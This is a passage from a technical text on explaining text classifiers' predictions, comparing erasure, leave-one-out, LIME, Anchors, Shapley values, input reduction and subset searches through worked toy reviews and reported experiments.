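Leave-one-out is the simplest case of erasure, which can also target parts of the network that no reader ever sees. In *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) erased single numbers in the vectors that represent words, hidden units in the network's intermediate layers, and whole words. They took −log P(correct label) as the model's error and scored each erased part by the proportional rise in that error:

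importance = (error after erasing − error before) / error before

The formula printed in the paper has the two numerator terms reversed, but the reported scores, in which positive numbers mean harm, match this version.

One experiment used GloVe vectors, a standard set of pretrained word vectors, with 50 numbers per word. The 31st number dominated almost every task, from tagging parts of speech to recognising names. When Li and colleagues removed it and retrained the model, the 26th number became dominant instead. When they removed both, the model spread its reliance over most of the others, and its performance did not drop. Both numbers track how common a word is. A high erasure score therefore shows that this trained model relies on a feature, but another model may do the task equally well without it.

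Li and colleagues also erased whole words from film-review sentences with five possible labels, and compared the effect on three networks. Erasing "masterpiece" gave a score of 3.3 for a simple recurrent network, 32 for an LSTM, which has gates that control what it remembers, and 104 for a bidirectional LSTM, which reads the sentence in both directions. Li and colleagues suggest that the gates help a network focus on words that express sentiment. Their formula may also contribute to the gap, because it magnifies changes in confident predictions. A fall in the correct label's probability from 0.99 to 0.50 gives a score of about 68, but a fall from 0.60 to 0.30 gives only about 1.4.

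Negative scores helped identify the causes of mistakes. In "skip work to see it at the first opportunity", the word "skip" scored −0.83, so the bidirectional LSTM was much better at recognising the phrase as praise when "skip" was removed. These scores measure a word's effect on the correct label, but explaining a prediction requires measuring its effect on the predicted label, even if that label is wrong.

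Li and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train another model to find the smallest set of words whose removal changes the label. This model earned a reward only if the label changed, and the reward was smaller the more words it removed. They applied it to hotel reviews with separate ratings for rooms, service, value and location. The reinforcement learner had to remove more words for a bidirectional LSTM than for a network with attention, and it sometimes deleted remarks about the wrong aspect of the hotel. They took the shorter, more relevant selections for the attention network as a sign that it was the better model, but these qualities are evidence that an explanation is plausible to a reader, not that it is faithful to how the network made its prediction.

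### What counts as removing a word

A neural network needs some input at every position, so there are several ways to remove a word. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) compare five in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. The table shows each one applied to "not" in "not bad".

| Way of removing "not" | What the classifier receives |
|---|---|
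| Delete the token | The one-word text "bad" |
| Zero its embedding | Two positions, with a vector of zeros in place of the vector for "not" |
| Mask it | A placeholder token, then "bad" |
| Block attention to it | Both tokens, but the network cannot draw any information from "not" |
| Marginalise over it | Many texts in which a language model has filled the gap, such as "too bad" and "very bad"; the method averages the outputs, giving likelier fillings more weight |

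Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, argue that the only way to remove a word consistently with the standard axioms of probability is to marginalise, averaging the classifier's output over replacements drawn according to the remaining words. This also changes what the score means, because it now depends on how easily the word can be guessed from its context. A language model choosing the replacements will usually restore an easily guessed word, which will then score close to zero however much the classifier relies on it.

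Texts with many words missing are unlike anything in the training data, which can distort the scores. Hase and colleagues found that masking words and blocking attention to them worked best for ordinary models. If a word appears more than once, the researcher must also decide whether to remove one occurrence or all of them.

### Leave-one-out on the two toy reviews

In Review A, "superb cast great film", the strong words "superb" and "great" are redundant, so deleting either one leaves the score at 1. Deleting "cast" or "film" also leaves it at 1, so all four words have a leave-one-out score of 0.

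Each zero correctly shows that removing that word alone does not change the score. But the list as a whole is misleading, because deleting "superb" and "great" together takes the score from 1 to 0, yet leave-one-out gives them the same zero as "cast" and "film". Covert and colleagues note that correlated features in general can all score near zero even if they are important as a group.

Review B, "not bad", scores 0.8. Without "not" it scores 0.1, so leave-one-out gives "not" 0.7. Without "bad" it scores 0.4, so "bad" gets 0.4. Both word scores are accurate, but they add up to 1.1, while the classifier's score rises by only 0.3 from the empty text to the full review. Deleting either word breaks up the same phrase, and leave-one-out attributes the full loss to each word. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025) use a similar example in *llmSHAP* to prove that leave-one-out scores need not add up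 to the change they are supposed to explain.

Leave-one-out scores also apply only to the exact text we started with. Feng and colleagues show this with a question-answering model and the question "What company won free advertisement due to QuickBooks contest?" After they removed "contest", "advertisement" was the most important word and "QuickBooks" was the least important. When they also removed "QuickBooks", "advertisement" became the least important.

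### LIME

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, removes many words at once and works out afterwards how much each one contributed. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced it in *Why Should I Trust You?*, and Mardaoui and Garreau (2020) describe the standard implementation for text in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*. It works as follows:

1. List the d distinct words in the document.
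2. Pick a number between 1 and d at random, choose that many words at random, and delete every occurrence of them. Repeat this to make 5,000 altered copies.
3. Run the classifier on each copy and record the probability of the label.
4. Give each copy a weight that falls as more words are missing.
5. Fit a linear model that predicts the recorded probabilities from which words are present, with the heavier copies counting more.
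6. Show the words with the largest coefficients.

The linear model is called a surrogate because it stands in for the classifier near this one document. If a copy keeps a share q of the distinct words, its weight is exp(−(1 − √q)² / 2ν²), where ν is the bandwidth, 0.25 by default. A copy with half the distinct words gets a weight of about 0.50, and one with a tenth gets about 0.02.

To keep the explanation short, Ribeiro and colleagues limit the surrogate to K words. They choose these words with the lasso and then refit the surrogate on them by ordinary least squares.

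"Why Should I Trust You?" (Ribeiro et al., 2016) applies LIME to a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. For one post, the important words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", from the message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. Despite its high held-out accuracy, the classifier would probably fail on posts from other sources.

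Mardaoui and Garreau checked LIME on models simple enough that the right answer is known. If the model only tests whether one word is present, LIME gives that word a coefficient of 1 and every other word 0. If the model requires several words together, those words get large coefficients and the rest get small ones. For a linear model, each coefficient is roughly proportional to the word's weight times its TF-IDF value, which is high for words that are frequent in the document but rare elsewhere.

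They are less satisfied with the bandwidth ν, because they know of no principled way to choose it. In one example, the coefficient of "came" was negative at a bandwidth of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2, so whether the word appeared to support or oppose the prediction depended on the bandwidth. They also prove that LIME's coefficients become stable with enough copies, but the number that guarantees this grows with the ninth power of d and includes a factor of e^(10/ν²), which has 70 digits at the default bandwidth. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing useful for 5,000 copies, although in their experiments on reviews with about 30 distinct words, the results with default settings matched the theory well.

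### Shapley values

Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a payoff among the players who earned it together. Here the players are words and the payoff is the classifier's score. The Shapley value of word i in a document of n words is

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ s(S with i) − s(S) ]

where S runs over every subset of the other words and |S| is the number of words in it. We get the same number by starting from the empty text, adding the words in a random order, noting how much the score changes when word i arrives, and averaging over all possible orders. The words keep their original positions in the text throughout.

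Review B has only two orders:

| Order of adding | Change due to "not" | Change due to "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| "not", then "bad" | 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1 | 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 |
| "bad", then "not" | 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 | 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4 |
| Average | 0.3 | 0 |

In Review A, whichever of "superb" and "great" is added first raises the score by 1, and the other adds nothing. Each comes first in half of the orders, so each gets 0.5. "Cast" and "film" get 0.

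For Review A, Shapley values are more informative than leave-one-out because they identify the two words that carry the sentiment. The value of 0.5 for "superb" is its share of the credit, not the effect of deleting it, which is zero.

The 0 for "bad" in Review B is easier to misread. "Bad" lowers the score by 0.4 when it is added first and raises it by 0.4 when it is added after "not", so the two effects cancel, while "cast" gets 0 because it never changes the score. A rationale that kept only the words with positive values would contain just "not", which the classifier labels negative.

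Lundberg and Lee (2017) argue for Shapley values in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, which introduced SHAP. They show that, among methods that explain a prediction as a baseline plus one score per feature, only Shapley values have three properties. Local accuracy means that the baseline and scores add up to the model's output. Missingness means that absent features get a score of zero. Consistency means that if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every context, the feature's score does not fall.

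This result assumes that we have already decided how to remove a word. SHAP averages the model's output over the values that the missing features could have taken, usually treating features as independent for simplicity. Deleting words instead would generally give different Shapley values for the same prediction, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer either method.

### One regression behind all of these scores

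Covert and colleagues show that LIME's linear fit can reproduce both leave-one-out scores and Shapley values. Only the weight on each altered copy of the text has to change, provided the fit does not penalize the coefficients.

| Copies that count in the fit | Resulting scores | "superb", "great" | "not", "bad" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full text and copies with one word missing | Leave-one-out | 0, 0 | 0.7, 0.4 |
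| The empty text and single words | Effect of each word alone | 1, 1 | −0.1, −0.4 |
| All copies, equally | Banzhaf values | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.3, 0 |
| All copies, with Shapley weights | Shapley values | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.3, 0 |

The values in the row for "not" range from −0.1 to 0.7, and those for "bad" range from −0.4 to 0.4, although the classifier and the review are the same. The values differ only because they are calculated from different altered texts.

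A word's Banzhaf value is its average effect over all subsets, weighted equally. Banzhaf values match the Shapley values here only because at most two words in each review affect the score. If Review A had a third word that was also sufficient on its own, each of the three would have a Shapley value of 1/3 but a Banzhaf value of 1/4, and the Banzhaf values would no longer add up to 1.

The Shapley weights are larger for copies that are nearly complete or nearly empty than for those in between. They are infinite for the full and empty texts, so the surrogate must match the classifier exactly on both. LIME's own weights do not require this. With equal weights, the best linear fit to Review A is 0.25 + 0.5 × superb + 0.5 × great, which predicts an impossible probability of 1.25 for the full review and is wrong by 0.25 on every copy. No linear model can fit this classifier well, but the coefficients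 alone do not show this. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that one can measure the surrogate's error on the altered copies and show it to the user.

### LIME and Anchors on simple text models

Anchors, a later method by the inventors of LIME, searches for the shortest set of words that keeps the prediction the same in at least 95% of altered copies of the text, by default. To make each copy, it gives every word outside the candidate set a 50% chance of being replaced by a placeholder. Unlike LIME, it treats each occurrence of a word separately.

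LIME and Anchors can highlight different words for the same prediction. *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data* (Lopardo and Garreau, 2022) tests both methods on models with known rules. One model labelled a review positive if it contained "good", or both "not" and "bad". For a review with all three words, LIME gave weight to all three, and most to "good". Anchors returned only "good", because that word is enough for a positive label.

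Another model required both "very" and "good". For "Food is very very very very good!", Anchors returned both words, but adding a fifth "very" could make "very" disappear from the explanation because of the 95% threshold. If "good" is kept, the prediction stays the same as long as at least one "very" remains. With four occurrences, the chance of that is 15/16, or 93.75%, which is too low for "good" to qualify alone. With five, it is 31/32, or 96.9%, which is enough. The model's rule is the same in both cases, and the repetition doesn't affect LIME.

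They then took logistic models, where the true contribution of each word is known, and compared the words in each explanation with an equal number of the truly most important words. They scored the overlap from 0 (no words in common) to 1 (identical sets).

| Reviews | LIME | Anchors |
|---|---|---|
| Restaurants | 0.96 | 0.67 |
| Yelp | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| IMDB | 0.94 | 0.22 |

This test favours LIME, since Anchors searches for a sufficient set of words rather than those with the largest contributions. Anchors also did worse than random search on sufficiency in the experiments by Hase and colleagues. LIME's high scores are less general than they look, because Lopardo and Garreau compared only as many words as the anchor contained, often one or two in their examples, and finding the top word is easier than finding the top ten. That may be why LIME did much worse in the hospital-note comparison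 by Naylor and colleagues, where it recovered only two of the leading terms of a logistic regression.

### When the model's output is random

A fine-tuned classifier normally returns the same probability for the same text, but a prompted language model samples its answer, so its output can change even when the input does not. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) therefore argue in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* that comparing one answer before a change with one answer after it is insufficient. Their method samples many answers to the original prompt and many to a version in which one word is replaced by a similar word. It then tests whether the two groups differ more than the answers to the original prompt differ from each other. Replacing a word with a similar one is a smaller change than deleting it, so the two approaches can rank words differently.

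If a model's output varies randomly between runs, Shapley values are no longer guaranteed to add up. Suppose the model gives the text "not" a score of 0.4 when we compute the Shapley value of "not" in Review B, but 0.5 when we run it again to compute the Shapley value of "bad". The Shapley values become 0.3 and −0.05, which sum to 0.25 instead of 0.3. Naudot and colleagues prove that the guarantee fails in general if the model is rerun each time a subset comes up. Words with equal measured effects still get equal Shapley values, and a word with no measured effect still gets zero. This last property offers little protection in practice, because random variation will usually give even an irrelevant word some measured effect.

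Storing the first output for each subset and reusing it makes the scores add up again. But the stored outputs are random draws, so a second analysis could give different scores, and Naudot and colleagues warn that storage can make the model look less random than it is. Averaging several outputs per subset makes the scores more stable but doesn't guarantee that they add up.

Setting the temperature, which controls the randomness of sampling, to zero does not eliminate variation between repeated runs. *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (2025) used GPT-4o to score summaries and computed Shapley values to measure how much each source document had contributed. Across ten repetitions at each of four temperatures, these values varied least at zero but still fluctuated noticeably.

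### How far these methods are wrappers

Leave-one-out, LIME and Shapley values are all wrapper methods because they need nothing from the classifier except its output. Leave-one-out corresponds to the first round of backward elimination, and scoring each word alone corresponds to the first round of forward selection.

Unlike static wrappers, these methods don't retrain the classifier. An older method, Shapley regression values, does; according to Lundberg and Lee, it trains a separate model on every subset of features and compares their predictions. Retraining can hide how much the original classifier relied on a feature. In the GloVe experiment, erasing the 31st number greatly harmed the trained model, but a model retrained without that number learned to use a substitute. To explain a decision that a classifier has already made, we need to know what that classifier used. Not retraining is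 therefore an advantage here, and it also saves computation.

These methods also borrow from the other two families. Leave-one-out and Shapley values give each word a score, and someone still has to choose how many of the top-ranked words to keep, as with a filter. LIME with the lasso contains an embedded method, since the penalty selects words while the surrogate is fitted. But the selection happens in the surrogate, so a coefficient of zero does not mean that the classifier ignored the word. The erasure method that Treviso and Martins tested is a wrapper guided by a filter. It zeroes the vector of the word with the most attention, runs the classifier again, and repeats until it has k words, so the attention weights determine which words it tries.

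## Can a search over groups of words find a better explanation?

Scoring groups of words avoids the problem leave-one-out has with redundant words, but there are usually far too many groups to try them all, so practical methods try only some. The simplest searches are forward selection and backward elimination, the greedy procedures also used to choose features for a whole model. They need much less computation on a single document, because scoring a subset takes only one model call.

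### Greedy search on the toy reviews

Here forward selection stops when no added word raises the score, and backward elimination stops when any further removal would change the prediction.

| Review | Forward selection | Backward elimination |
|---|---|---|
| A, "superb cast great film" | Adds "superb" or "great", which raises the score from 0 to 1, then stops | Drops "cast", "film" and one of the two strong words, then stops with the other |
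| B, "not bad" | Adds nothing, because "not" alone would lower the score from 0.5 to 0.4, and "bad" alone would lower it to 0.1 | Drops nothing, because removing either word would turn the prediction negative |

Backward elimination does better on Review B because both words are there from the start. On Review A, both searches end with one word, and their tie-breaking rules determine which one. A reader who sees only "superb" learns that one word was enough, but not that "great" would have done just as well.

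For a document of n words, backward elimination takes at most n(n + 1)/2 model calls. That is 210 calls for a twenty-word review, but about 300,000 for a film review of 774 tokens.

### Several sufficient sets for one prediction

Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, used backward elimination to find several separate explanations of the same prediction. Each explanation, which they call a sufficient input subset, is a set of words that keeps the score at or above a chosen threshold when an average vector replaces every other word. Their method repeatedly removes the word that matters least until none are left. It then puts words back in reverse order until the score reaches the threshold, and these words form the first set. The method deletes that set from the document and repeats the process on the rest, until the remaining words can no longer reach the threshold.

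On Review A, with a threshold of 0.5, this procedure finds two sets, one containing "superb" and the other "great". It then stops because the remaining words, "cast film", score 0. The two sets show that "superb" and "great" are redundant, which neither leave-one-out nor a single greedy search can show.

The method removes every word before putting any back because the score can fall below the threshold and recover later. In Review B, removing "bad" lowers the score from 0.8 to 0.4, and then removing "not" raises it to 0.5. The method returns both words with a threshold of 0.6 but none with a threshold of 0.5, because at 0.5 the classifier labels even the empty text positive. Carter and colleagues regard such a prediction as a default decision, which is hard to attribute to particular words.

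A test of the method used beer reviews and an LSTM that predicted the rating for aroma. In one review, the method found three separate sets of words, each enough for a positive prediction. The words that rank highest individually do not always form the best group. The same number of words taken from the top of the rankings produced by LIME and other attribution methods often gave a score far below the threshold for a positive prediction.

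### Input reduction

Feng and colleagues applied backward elimination, which they called input reduction, to three neural models and got explanations that made no sense to people. The first model worked on SQuAD, a reading comprehension dataset where each answer is a stretch of text in a given paragraph. The second worked on SNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. The third answered questions about images from the VQA dataset. Feng and colleagues shortened only the question or the hypothesis, not the paragraph, premise or image.

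Input reduction removes the least important word at each step, as long as the model's answer stays the same. Measuring importance by leave-one-out takes one model call per word at every step. The dot product of the word's vector and the gradient approximates this measure with one forward and one backward pass for all the words together, and it reportedly picked the same words for removal. Input reduction therefore combines two families of methods, because it uses a filter's score to pick the next word to drop and a wrapper's query to the model to check whether the prediction stays the same.

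Input reduction used beam search to look for the shortest possible inputs, keeping several partly reduced versions at once instead of committing to one. At each step, the search could remove any of the five least important words, with fewer options as the sentence got shorter. The inputs shrank to an average of 2.27 words on SQuAD, 1.50 on SNLI and 2.30 on VQA. The models' confidence fell slightly on SQuAD and SNLI, and rose on VQA. The SQuAD model correctly answered "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" with a confidence of 0.78. When input reduction left only the word "did", the model gave the same answer with a confidence of 0.91.

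Feng and colleagues then took 200 correctly answered examples from each task and asked crowd workers to answer them. One group saw the full inputs and another saw the reduced ones. The last column of the table comes from a later experiment with models fine-tuned to be less confident on fragments.

| Task | Human accuracy, full input | Human accuracy, reduced input | Human accuracy, reduced input after fine-tuning |
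|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (F1 score) | 80.58 | 31.72 | 51.61 |
| SNLI, entailment | 76.40% | 27.66% | 32.37% |
| SNLI, neutral | 55.40% | 52.66% | 50.50% |
| SNLI, contradiction | 76.20% | 60.60% | 63.90% |
| VQA | 76.11% | 40.60% | 51.85% |

On SNLI entailment, people given the reduced hypotheses were less accurate than random guessing among the three labels. Workers also compared each reduced input with a version of the same length made by deleting words at random. They preferred the reduced input between 42% and 62% of the time, depending on the task, so the reduced inputs looked almost random to them.

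These results show that the explanations are implausible, but not that they are unfaithful. Given the paragraph, the word "did" was enough for the model. Some of the fragments may even reflect what models learn from the data. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that SNLI hypotheses contain clues to the label that let a model do well without the premise. When they gave reduced SNLI inputs to a network with a different architecture, it made the same prediction 81.3% of the time. We would expect much less agreement if the fragments exploited only quirks of one trained network.

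### Overconfidence on fragments

Feng and colleagues attribute the strange reductions to overconfidence. Ordinary training rewards a model for giving the correct label a high probability on complete inputs, but does not train it to assign lower probabilities when a fragment no longer supports any answer.

Feng and colleagues give the example of a question about where the Broncos practised for the Super Bowl. The paragraph names the practice grounds of both teams, but the first word that input reduction removes is "Broncos". Without it, people cannot tell which team the question is about, but the model's confidence in where the answer starts rises from 0.90 to 0.92. Feng and colleagues attribute this to the model, not the explanation method, because leave-one-out would correctly show that the model barely uses the word. Reduction can also expose failures that leave-one-out misses because they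 appear only after several words are removed. Versions of the SQuAD model saved earlier in training behaved in much the same way, so stopping training sooner does not solve the problem.

Their remedy was to fine-tune each model on complete and reduced inputs together, maximising

Σ log f(y | x) + λ Σ H(f(· | x̃))

The first sum rewards high probability for the correct label y on a complete input x. In the second, x̃ is a reduced input and H is entropy, which is highest when the model assigns every label the same probability. The weight λ sets the balance between the two sums.

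Accuracy on complete inputs hardly changed, rising from 77.41% to 78.03% on SQuAD and changing by less than 0.1 points on the other two tasks. The reduced inputs grew to an average of 4.97 words on SQuAD, 2.20 on SNLI and 2.87 on VQA. The question about Tesla now shrank to "spend Astor money on?" instead of "did". Fine-tuning on randomly shortened inputs gave no such benefit. People's accuracy improved a lot on SQuAD but only a little on SNLI, where they still got only about a third of the entailment examples right and did slightly worse than before on the neutral ones.

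Researchers have since applied a similar idea to large language models by shortening their prompts. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) removed an average of 65.3% of the characters from prompts containing worked examples without changing the content of the output. It could remove far more text for two models with about 70 billion parameters than for smaller ones. *Prompt Minimization* (2026) suggests that such shortened prompts may clarify which information a model relies on. Shorter prompts clearly save money, but given Feng and colleagues' experiments, an unchanged output is weak evidence that the model processed the full prompt sensibly.

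### Why unfamiliar inputs distort explanations

A text with most of its words missing is an out-of-distribution input, unlike anything in the training data. A common worry is that the model's confidence falls because the text looks strange, not because an important word is gone. Hase and colleagues think this objection needs strengthening, because for a given trained model, removing the word did change the output, and in that sense the cause is clear.

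Hase and colleagues argue that people expect an explanation to show what the model learned about the words from its training data. But on inputs unlike that data, the model's output depends heavily on factors the data did not determine, such as the random seed, which sets the model's starting weights, and the designer's choice of settings. They call explanations based on such outputs "socially misaligned", a term from Jacovi and Goldberg for explanations that convey a different kind of information than people expect.

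Their example is a BERT model trained to classify the sentiment of single words from a dictionary. To find the importance of "superb", we replace it with BERT's mask token and see how far the score falls. The mask never occurred in the training data, so that data doesn't determine its score. Suppose two training runs both give "superb" a score of 0.95, but one gives the mask 0.50 and the other gives it 0.90. The importance of "superb" is then 0.45 in the first run and 0.05 in the second, although both models learned the same thing about the word.

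The problem is worse for some ways of removing words than for others. Hase and colleagues compared their five ways by training ten BERT and ten RoBERTa models on each of two datasets, removing 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random, and measuring how far accuracy fell. It fell least with masking and blocking attention. With BERT on SST-2, a dataset of film-review sentences, replacing word vectors with zeros lowered accuracy by up to 10.45 points more than masking did. With RoBERTa, deleting tokens lowered it by up to 4.72 points more than blocking attention did.

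Averaging over replacements proposed by a language model was regularly more than ten points worse than the best method. This is surprising, because it is the only one of the five methods that gives the classifier complete sentences, and Covert and colleagues favour it on theoretical grounds. It may do worse because a language model filling in half of a review can easily change the review's meaning. Accuracy is only a rough measure of how unfamiliar a text is, since even an ideal classifier would make more mistakes with most of the words gone.

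### Counterfactual training

Hase and colleagues propose including shortened texts in training so that they are familiar to the classifier. In this method, which they call counterfactual training, each document in a training batch gets an added copy that keeps only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens, chosen at random, and has the original label. This improved accuracy on texts with missing words by up to 22.9 points and almost eliminated the differences between the methods of removing words. It lowered accuracy on complete texts by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets.

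Counterfactual training differs from the entropy fine-tuning that Feng and colleagues used, which trains the model to favor no label on fragments where it is overconfident. Counterfactual training uses random fragments that keep their original labels, so the model learns to use whatever evidence is left. If the deletions have removed all the evidence, the best the model can do is give each label a probability equal to its frequency.

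Explanations of the retrained models usually got worse scores. With random search, comprehensiveness fell on every dataset, by as much as 24.16 points, and sufficiency on SNLI was 16.92 points worse. Hase and colleagues see this as support for their argument that a search on an ordinary model scores well partly because it can easily find odd fragments on which the model behaves erratically, with its confidence pushed close to 0 or 1.

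Counterfactual training has two limitations. It deletes words at random, while the later search chooses its deletions carefully, so the seed probably still has some influence. It also produces a different classifier, so it can help someone who is about to train a model but can't explain a decision that an ordinary model has already made.

### Parallel local search

Greedy search changes a set of words in one direction only, by adding or by removing. Local search keeps the size of the set fixed and swaps words in and out. Hase and colleagues introduced a version called parallel local search:

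1. Fix k, the number of words to keep.
2. Start ten separate runs, each with a random set of k words, and score each set with one model call.
3. In each run, swap one selected word for an unselected one. If any run has already tried the resulting set, keep swapping until the set is new.
4. Score the new set, and move to it only if it beats the current one.
5. Stop when each run has used 100 model calls, and return the best set from any run.

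The score is whichever measure the explanation should do well on, sufficiency or comprehensiveness.

They compared this with LIME, Anchors, integrated gradients (which averages gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one) and several other searches, including random search, which tries random sets of k words and keeps the best. Each method could use about 1,000 passes through the model per explanation. The table shows average results, in percentage points, for ordinary BERT models on 500 documents from each of five datasets. Lower sufficiency and higher comprehensiveness are better.

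| Dataset | Average tokens | Sufficiency: LIME | Random search | Parallel local search | Comprehensiveness: LIME | Random search | Parallel local search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 24 | 20.00 | −1.54 | −1.65 | 82.18 | 87.36 | 87.95 |
| BoolQ | 120 | 2.15 | −0.58 | −1.17 | 52.02 | 55.78 | 72.78 |
| FEVER | 279 | −0.24 | −1.51 | −2.04 | 33.86 | 32.47 | 37.72 |
| MultiRC | 315 | −5.20 | −7.42 | −10.17 | 39.75 | 35.29 | 39.95 |
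| Evidence Inference | 482 | −16.07 | −17.05 | −20.76 | 47.60 | 42.81 | 56.31 |

Including the models with counterfactual training, there were ten comparisons on each measure. Random search beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of them, by up to 21.5 points, but LIME beat random search on comprehensiveness in seven. Parallel local search was the only method that consistently beat random search. It was best on sufficiency in all ten comparisons and on comprehensiveness in nine, although two of those nine differences were not statistically significant.

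Random search does so well on SNLI partly because the texts are short. There are only 2,024 ways to keep three tokens out of 24, so 1,000 random tries cover a large share of them. With twelve tokens out of 120, there are about 10¹⁶ ways, so a search that builds on its earlier results helps more. On BoolQ, parallel local search beat random search by 17 points on comprehensiveness.

Hase and colleagues averaged each measure over four explanation lengths and gave the searches 1,000 passes for each length. LIME used only about 1,000 passes in total, because it produced one ranking and used it for all four lengths. When the searches were limited to 1,000 passes across the four lengths, they beat LIME in 15 of 24 comparisons and lost in eight. Under this limit, LIME won on comprehensiveness for all three datasets with the longest documents. On MultiRC, for example, it scored 39.75 with ordinary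 models, against 28.38 for parallel local search. So LIME may still be the better choice for long documents when only a few hundred passes are available per explanation.

### Searching for a high score

These searches also have an advantage over LIME because they optimise the measure later used to evaluate them. In *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, Zhou and Shah (2022) ask why anyone would use another method if a good score on the measure makes an explanation good. They used beam search to rank the words in film-review sentences to maximise comprehensiveness minus sufficiency. Averaged over all explanation lengths, this difference was 0.720 for their search, 0.649 for LIME, 0.578 for SHAP, 0.469 for leave-one-out and 0.006 for a random ranking.

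One objection is that a search might find words that exploit the model's weaknesses, as input reduction did. This would be an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when people optimise for it. Zhou and Shah checked their rankings on other measures and on tasks where the important words were known in advance. The rankings did well on average, and there was no strong evidence that they exploited the model. But the experiments used an ordinary model and deleted words from its inputs, so Hase and colleagues' concerns about unfamiliar inputs still apply.

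Zhou and Shah also prove that, on some measures, no method can beat leave-one-out. One such measure is how often removing the top-ranked word changes the prediction, which is close to the definition of leave-one-out. Rankings of explanation methods therefore depend partly on how closely each method's definition resembles the measure. Parallel local search's lead over LIME is good evidence that it finds better sets of words by the chosen measure, but weaker evidence that those sets are more faithful in general.

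### How hard it is to find the smallest set

None of these searches guarantees the smallest sufficient set. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of minimal set. A sufficient set is subset-minimal if removing any of its words would make it insufficient. It is cardinally minimal if no sufficient set in the document has fewer words. For the classifier that accepted either "good" or the pair "not" and "bad", the pair is subset-minimal in a review with all three words, but only "good" is cardinally minimal.

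Backward elimination may not find even a subset-minimal explanation of a single prediction, because adding a word can lower the score as well as raise it. In Review B, for example, it keeps "not" and "bad" because removing either one changes the prediction, but removing both restores the positive label. The empty set is therefore sufficient by this definition, so the pair is not minimal. For neural networks, finding a subset-minimal set for one prediction is NP-hard.

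The problem is easier for a whole model than for one of its decisions. If we want one set of features that preserves the predictions on average over many inputs, adding a feature to the set never lowers that average. Backward elimination therefore always ends with a subset-minimal set, and it does so in a reasonable time if a fixed collection of examples represents the data.

Finding the smallest sufficient set of words for one prediction is also hard. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, prove that the problem is NP-complete for neural networks even in its simplest form, where a fixed placeholder replaces each removed word. It is harder still if the prediction must stay the same under random replacements, or under every replacement within some range. They also show that it is NP-hard to guarantee a set within a factor of n^(1−ε) of the smallest size, for any ε above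 zero, where n is the number of input features. The whole document is at most n times the smallest size, unless the empty set is sufficient, so this result rules out almost any useful guarantee.

These are worst-case results, and ordinary documents may be much easier. Hase and colleagues tested their searches on SST-2 sentences short enough that they could try every set of words. Parallel local search achieved the best possible sufficiency and a comprehensiveness of 56.28 points, compared with the best possible 56.29.

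Bassan, Eliav and Gur avoid the search by training the classifier to mark a sufficient set of words along with each prediction, which makes theirs an embedded method. On IMDB film reviews, their method took about a millisecond per explanation, while the search method of Carter and colleagues took 14.9 seconds. The results were otherwise similar, with the trained model keeping 29% of the tokens and producing sufficient sets 98.1% of the time, compared with 23% and 97.9% for the search. On SNLI, the trained model's sets were sufficient far more often (95.9% against 49.3%), but it kept 39% of the tokens, while the search kept 13%. Training this way reduced accuracy by less than one point on each dataset.

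### What a short sufficient set explains

A sufficient set shows only which words would have been enough for the model to make the same prediction, but this can help to diagnose mistakes. In *Adapt or Get Left Behind*, Rietzler, Stabinger and colleagues (2019) used input reduction on BERT models that judge the sentiment towards one aspect of a restaurant or laptop. A standard BERT model misread "The staff should be a bit more friendly" as praise, and its reduced input was "friendly". A version with further training on restaurant reviews correctly called the sentence negative, and its reduced input was "should". Rietzler and colleagues always kept the words that name the aspect, such as "staff". They found most of their examples readable, so input reduction doesn't always end in nonsense, though they discuss only a small selection of sentences.

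Sufficient sets can also reveal differences between models with similar accuracy. Carter and colleagues compared their LSTM with a convolutional network, which looks for short patterns of neighbouring words. A set that was sufficient for one network was typically not sufficient for the other. Many of the convolutional network's sets were general praise, such as "delicious" or "very nice", which suggests that it was worse than the LSTM at separating remarks about aroma from remarks about taste or appearance.

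A short set leaves out words that counted against the model's prediction. Lopardo and Garreau built a classifier that gave "good" a weight of +5, "love" a weight of −1 and all other words no weight. For a positive review containing both words, Anchors returned only "good". LIME gave weight to both, so a reader could see that "love" had counted against the label.

A search can also leave out words that the model needed to process. Hase and colleagues discuss an example from critics of search, in which a model decides whether a sequence contains more 8s than 1s. When the sequence does, a search for the smallest sufficient set returns a single 8, because one 8 and no 1s gives the same answer. But the model had to count all the digits, and the critics found evidence that a trained model does so. Hase and colleagues reply that the fault is in the goal, not the search. If "used by the model" had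 a precise definition, a search could look for the digits that meet it. Switching the goal to comprehensiveness would not be enough. In a sequence with three 8s and two 1s, removing the 8s lowers the model's confidence most, so the explanation would still leave out the 1s.

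## What do gradients and attention weights pick out when used as filters?

A search over subsets of words can take hundreds of model calls to explain one prediction. A filter usually needs far fewer, because it ranks words by quantities from inside the network, usually gradients or attention weights.

### The gradient as a shortcut to leave-one-out

A neural network represents word i as a vector eᵢ, often with several hundred numbers. The gradient of the score s with respect to this vector, written gᵢ, lists how fast the score changes as each number increases. If the vector changes by a small amount δ, the score changes by about gᵢ · δ, where the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the products.

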